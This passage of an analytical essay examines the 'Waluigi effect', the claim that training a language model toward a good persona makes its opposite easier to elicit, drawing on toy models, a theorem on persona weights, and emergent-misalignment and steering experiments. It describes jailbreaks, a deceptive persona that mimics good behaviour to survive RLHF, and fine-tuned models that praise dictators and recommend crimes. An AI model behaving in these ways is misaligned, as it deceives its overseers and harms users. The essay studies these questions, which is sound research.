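The average wait for a B depends on the length of the window. Starting from a window full of As, it is 2,050 tokens for a ten-token window, about two million for a 20-token window, and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for a 100-token window, where this Waluigi would never appear in practice. A Waluigi who prints B only once in 1,000 tokens is harder to exclude. Even after 2,048 As, he keeps 11% of the weight, and the average wait is under 9,000 tokens. This assumes that he began with the same weight as Luigi. If he began at 1 in 1,024, the wait would be about eight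 million tokens, so the answer again depends on the unknown prior.

Real models might lose earlier evidence sooner than the size of their context windows suggests. One commenter expected a model to retain one large piece of evidence better than many small ones, which would favour Waluigi. Bigelow and colleagues later found that each further example counted for less than the one before, which fits this expectation. But a reader of Nardo's second post noted that a model which always keeps its first token in view could retain a marker meaning "this is Luigi", which would stop the drift. An instruction that stays at the top of a chatbot's context window might have the same effect.

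The toy models also assume that Waluigi never turns back, but fiction has plenty of characters who do, or who were good all along, like Captain Renault in *Casablanca*. Nardo agreed that such double agents keep some weight after a chatbot goes rogue, but guessed that it was small. As evidence, Nardo cited a collection of Bing Chat transcripts in which the chatbot turned rude and never turned polite again. People had picked those transcripts because the chatbot behaved badly, so they are a poor sample for measuring how often it recovers.

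Pope reported cases in which the model returned to good behavior. In one story prompt, an AI called VAUNT often took over the world by force and then, about half the time, became benevolent around the thirtieth event. Pope also tried Nardo's jailbreak, which worked once, but ChatGPT returned to its normal manner at the next question. Another commenter got one forbidden answer and then a refusal. Nardo replied that the second request had asked the character to prove his loyalty twice in quick succession, and that the model stopped treating the text as fiction because this was bad plotting. That may well be right, but if the chatbot leaves a state after one clumsy plot turn, the state is a weak attractor.

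## Does training a good character make its opposite easier to reach? Theory and experiments to 2026

### The dispute over RLHF

Nardo's examples mostly use prompts, but the claim also covers training. Nardo argues that RLHF can't remove a Waluigi that pretends to be Luigi, because raters only see behaviour. A Waluigi that acts like Luigi throughout training gets the same scores as Luigi, so the scores don't favour either character.

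Pope replied that RLHF penalises every persona in proportion to its lapses. On both his account and Nardo's, training penalises a persona that pretends to be good but occasionally lapses, and doesn't penalise one that never does. They mainly disagree about how many of a pretrained model's inverse personas would get through thousands of training conversations, some written to provoke bad behaviour, without lapsing once.

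In the idealised mixture, training makes a perfect pretender easier to reach, but only to a limited extent. The number of bits needed to specify the pretender falls by at most the number needed to specify Luigi at the start, which is the same limit that applies to a prompt. If Luigi starts with 10% of the weight and training eliminates everyone except him and a rare pretender, specifying the pretender takes only 3.3 fewer bits.

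A network doesn't store a list of weights for personas, however, and a commenter named cfoster0 asked how updates that reward Luigi would strengthen Waluigi. Another commenter, MadHatter, proposed a circuit whose output reverses when an internal value changes sign. In a toy version, suppose the network scores each reply for helpfulness, multiplies the score by s, and adds the result to the reply's log probability. If a good reply scores 2 and a bad one −2, the odds are about 55 to 1 for the good reply when s = 1, and 55 to 1 against it when s = −1. If RLHF doubles the scores, both figures rise to about 3,000 to 1, so better training would produce a more thorough Waluigi when s is negative. But the proposal doesn't explain what would flip s, and RLHF would also penalise anything that flipped it during training.

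### What a test would have to compare

One reader of Nardo's post suggested checking whether RLHF-trained models show more Waluigi-like behaviour than base models, which are pretrained but have had no assistant training. A full test also needs an unrelated persona that takes about as many bits to specify in the base model as the inverse does. The made-up figures below show why.

| What is going on | Inverse, base model | Inverse, trained model | Unrelated persona, base model | Unrelated persona, trained model |
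|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" is a common concept | 6 bits | 6 bits | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| Training makes every persona easier to summon | 20 bits | 15 bits | 20 bits | 15 bits |
| Training Luigi brings Waluigi closer | 20 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Training Luigi pushes Waluigi away | 20 bits | 30 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits |

Nardo's argument predicts that training reduces the number of bits needed to reach the inverse by more than it does for the unrelated persona. Someone who measured only the trained model would find that the inverse needs the fewest bits in the top row, where training had no effect. If they also measured the base model but not the unrelated persona, they would count the second row as support for the argument.

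### A theorem about compensation

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical answer to the request for a causal path. They combine personas by multiplying probabilities:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Here o is a possible next token, and the weights β add up to one. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted average, much like the logit averaging in Nardo's post. A Bayesian mixture doesn't average this way. Each weight is therefore a persona's share of influence over every token, not the probability that this persona is speaking.

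A persona's profile v is its log probability for each token minus the average of those log probabilities under P. The inner product of two profiles is the average of their product under P. It is positive when the two personas tend to favour the same tokens and negative when one tends to favour tokens the other disfavours. If the personas' weights change slightly, the model's log probabilities change by about the sum, over all personas, of each one's weight change times its profile.

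Theorem 19 limits the size of that total change to ε, so the change's inner product with Luigi's profile can't exceed ε times the profile's length. If Luigi's own gain would make the inner product exceed that bound, at least one other contribution to it must be negative.

Suppose Luigi gains 0.1, his profile has length 1, and the limit is 0.04. Waluigi's inner product with Luigi is −0.5, and a neutral persona's is 0. If Waluigi gains x and the neutral persona supplies the weight for both, the limit requires

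0.1 × 1 + x × (−0.5) ≤ 0.04, so x ≥ 0.12.

Waluigi gains at least 0.12. If it gains exactly 0.12, the neutral persona loses 0.22. This is possible, for example, when Waluigi's profile is exactly −0.5 times Luigi's and the neutral persona gives every token equal probability. The total change is then 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04 times Luigi's profile.

But the weight Luigi gains can instead come from another benevolent persona, such as a milder Luigi whose profile is 0.6 times the original's. Moving 0.1 of weight from the milder Luigi to the original produces a total change of 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04, as before, and Waluigi gains nothing. The theorem allows for this by subtracting any weight taken from personas aligned with Luigi. Training that turns a fairly helpful assistant into a very helpful one looks more like this case than the first.

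The paper also says that Waluigi's weight must rise in the special case where he is the only persona with a negative inner product and no aligned persona loses weight. This case is impossible because the paper counts an inner product of zero as aligned, which makes every persona except Waluigi aligned. If none of them loses weight and Luigi gains 0.1, Waluigi must lose at least 0.1 to keep the total at one. His loss pushes behaviour further towards Luigi and breaks the limit. The example above works only because the neutral persona loses weight, which the special case forbids. The general inequality still holds, but it doesn't show that Waluigi is the persona who gains weight.

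The result also depends on a tight limit. If the limit were 0.1, Luigi could gain 0.1 from the neutral persona without Waluigi. Lee and colleagues relate the limit to the penalty that developers often place on KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old. The divergence is roughly ε²/2, so the original limit and 0.1 correspond to 0.0008 and 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Waluigi is needed only when the developer wants more Luigi with almost no change in behaviour, which would be an unusual goal for RLHF.

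A further theorem in the paper supports deliberately bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing him. If his profile adds a new and relevant direction of change, the best small update can reduce bad outcomes by more than it could without him. But this comparison doesn't count the change needed to bring him out.

This analysis doesn't measure description length. β isn't a probability, so −log₂ β isn't Nardo's semiotic complexity. In the example, the output also moved towards Luigi even though Waluigi's weight increased. Lee and colleagues describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline that doesn't identify mechanisms in any particular model, and they call terms such as "Luigi" and "Waluigi" "heuristic names for directions or components".

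### Training towards a trait and back again

The experiment closest to Nardo's claim predates the theorem. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two small pretrained models, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B, on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a good trait, then trained the resulting models on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. One version used positive and negative film reviews, and the other used safe and unsafe answers to users. Separate scoring models rated the output.

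Models with more positive training scored better at first, but their scores dropped faster when the negative training began and ended up lower. This is what we would expect if, as Nardo argues, training a good character makes its opposite easier to reach.

Ji and colleagues instead explain it by treating a language model as a compressor of its training data. They derive that further training disturbs the model's fit to a dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size, a result they call elasticity. There is far more pretraining data than alignment data, so a little extra training undoes a lot of alignment and moves the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. In line with this, the early drop was faster in larger models and in models pretrained on more text.

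Elasticity explains the fast drop better than the final level. A model that was only returning to its pretrained behaviour should level off near the same place however much positive training it had received, but the heavily trained models ended lower. So an effect specific to the opposite trait remains possible.

The design can't settle whether heavier training on a trait makes its opposite, in particular, easier to reach. Comparing heavier with lighter training partly meets the requirement for a base model, but the design only tests switching from each trait to its own opposite. If the heavily trained models had also switched faster to an unrelated style, such as legal prose, the finding would be about how easily any new training displaces a heavily trained trait.

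In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during training and trained each on the others' answers. Training a model back toward an earlier stage gave a lower training loss than training it forward toward a later one in all 27 comparisons, for example 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama2-7B on general instructions. They call the backward step "inverse alignment", but an earlier version of an assistant is a less trained character, not an opposite one. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the elasticity account and links the reversion to examples that differ sharply from what the aligned model would predict. Examples of the opposite character would often fit that description, but so would examples of many unrelated characters.

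### A little bad data, a broadly bad character

Researchers have also trained finished assistants on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 fixed in advance. The effect, which they named emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

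Later work has found larger shifts. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 93.3 out of 100 for alignment before training, 41.9 after training on insecure code, and 93.6 after training on secure code.

Some of the resulting characters have names that suggest Waluigis. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini after reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect advice. The model referred to personas other than ChatGPT, including "AntiGPT" and DAN, on substantially more prompts than a version rewarded for correct advice did. But people had been writing about DAN online since early 2023, so the model could have learned these characters from text rather than derived them from its own good character.

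These experiments show that a few thousand examples on one subject are enough to give a trained assistant a broadly bad character. They lack the other two comparisons. The secure-code control rules out that any training on code would have this effect, but it doesn't test an unrelated persona. A suitable control would train the model on a few thousand coding examples written in the manner of a pirate, then test whether it talked like a pirate about everything else. If it did, emergent misalignment would mostly show that models generalise from a narrow sample to a whole character.

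### Looking for the sign that flips

Nadaf's experiments search the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for something like MadHatter's reversible value. The model wrote a reply under neutral instructions, then read it twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Because the reply was identical both times, the difference in internal activity reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. The four sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give about 0.0008.

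Nadaf then trained the model on bad data while removing these directions from its activity at every step. This reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without training it on bad data, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, while adding a random direction of the same strength produced none.

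So a few directions run from a cautious speaker to a reckless one, and pushing the assistant along them makes it misbehave. This is the kind of structure MadHatter had in mind, but it doesn't show that training the good character built it. Nadaf extracted the directions from a model that was already an assistant and leaves their origin open. They may already exist in the base model, whose training text describes many reckless people. The comparison with a random direction also doesn't show that the reckless persona is easier to reach than an unrelated one, since a pirate direction might work just as well at producing pirates.

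Some evidence also counts against the simplest version of the idea, in which the bad character is just the assistant with its sign reversed. Nadaf's bad directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.565 (1 would mean identical) with a direction that other researchers had identified with the assistant persona. Nadaf took that shared component out of the bad directions and repeated the removal experiment with what remained. Misalignment still fell to zero. But the removal also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour that the model was supposed to learn, so it may have destroyed the model's ability to represent any bad character.

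*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives better support for the idea that a reversal reuses existing traits. Training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering the misaligned model along an honesty direction extracted from the original model cut that rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. The misaligned model still used roughly the same direction for honesty, much as Nardo's Waluigi keeps Luigi's list of traits and changes their valences. About half of the misalignment remained, so either the training changed more than honesty or the steering didn't fully reverse the change in honesty.

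The result most like a Waluigi effect in training comes from attempts to prevent the bad character. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that steering a model away from the bad persona while training it on bad medical advice made the misalignment spread more. Nadaf cites figures from Drake and Eberstadt in which misalignment rose from 24% to 51% with this kind of steering, in a model with 7 billion parameters and with only one training run per condition. Their explanation is that the steering pushes the model too far towards the good side, and the model then learns during training to counteract it. Presumably what it learned remains when the steering stops. This shows how pressure towards good behaviour can backfire, but the training data was bad, whereas Nardo's claim is about training on good behaviour.

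One of Nadaf's measurements suggests a more ordinary reason why an assistant's good character gives way. Nadaf calculated whether the first step of training would favour prepared misaligned answers over aligned ones. A step on insecure code did (cosine 0.019), but a step on harmless chat did so slightly more (0.023), compared with 0.000003 for a random step. Almost any real text therefore seems to weaken the assistant's good character at first. This resembles the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe, although Nadaf doesn't establish the cause. The kind of data matters by the end of training, when a mixture of bad data from four subjects made 26.9% of answers misaligned, compared with only 1% for a harmless mixture of the same size.

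### Persona prompts before and after training

These studies lack a comparison with base models, but *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven open models before and after assistant training. The researchers changed one attribute of a persona in the prompt, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how much the odds between two answers shifted. This shift can also be expressed in bits.

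Training multiplied the average size of these shifts by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the model. In OLMo-3, the first stage of assistant training strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, though the effect of gender shrank. Zhou and colleagues also studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs and is the stage closest to RLHF. In the three models where they could isolate this stage, multiplying every attribute's effect by the same number captured most of the change.

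Trained models therefore often respond more strongly to persona prompts in general, as in the second row of the table of made-up figures. If a villain became easier to elicit after training, that would be weak evidence for Nardo's argument unless unrelated characters had become easier to elicit by a smaller amount. The study's 57 attributes include demographics, values and health, but it doesn't compare the assistant's opposite with an unrelated character.

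The method is also incomplete because it measures how much a hint in the prompt raises a persona's odds, but not how low those odds were to begin with. If a Waluigi starts 20 bits behind Luigi and each hint adds 2 bits, ten hints make the two equally likely. Training that doubled the effect of each hint would reduce this to five, but if it also widened the starting gap to 40 bits, it would take ten again. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* also reports measurements in bits, but they describe how far a model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted, not how improbable a persona was at the start.
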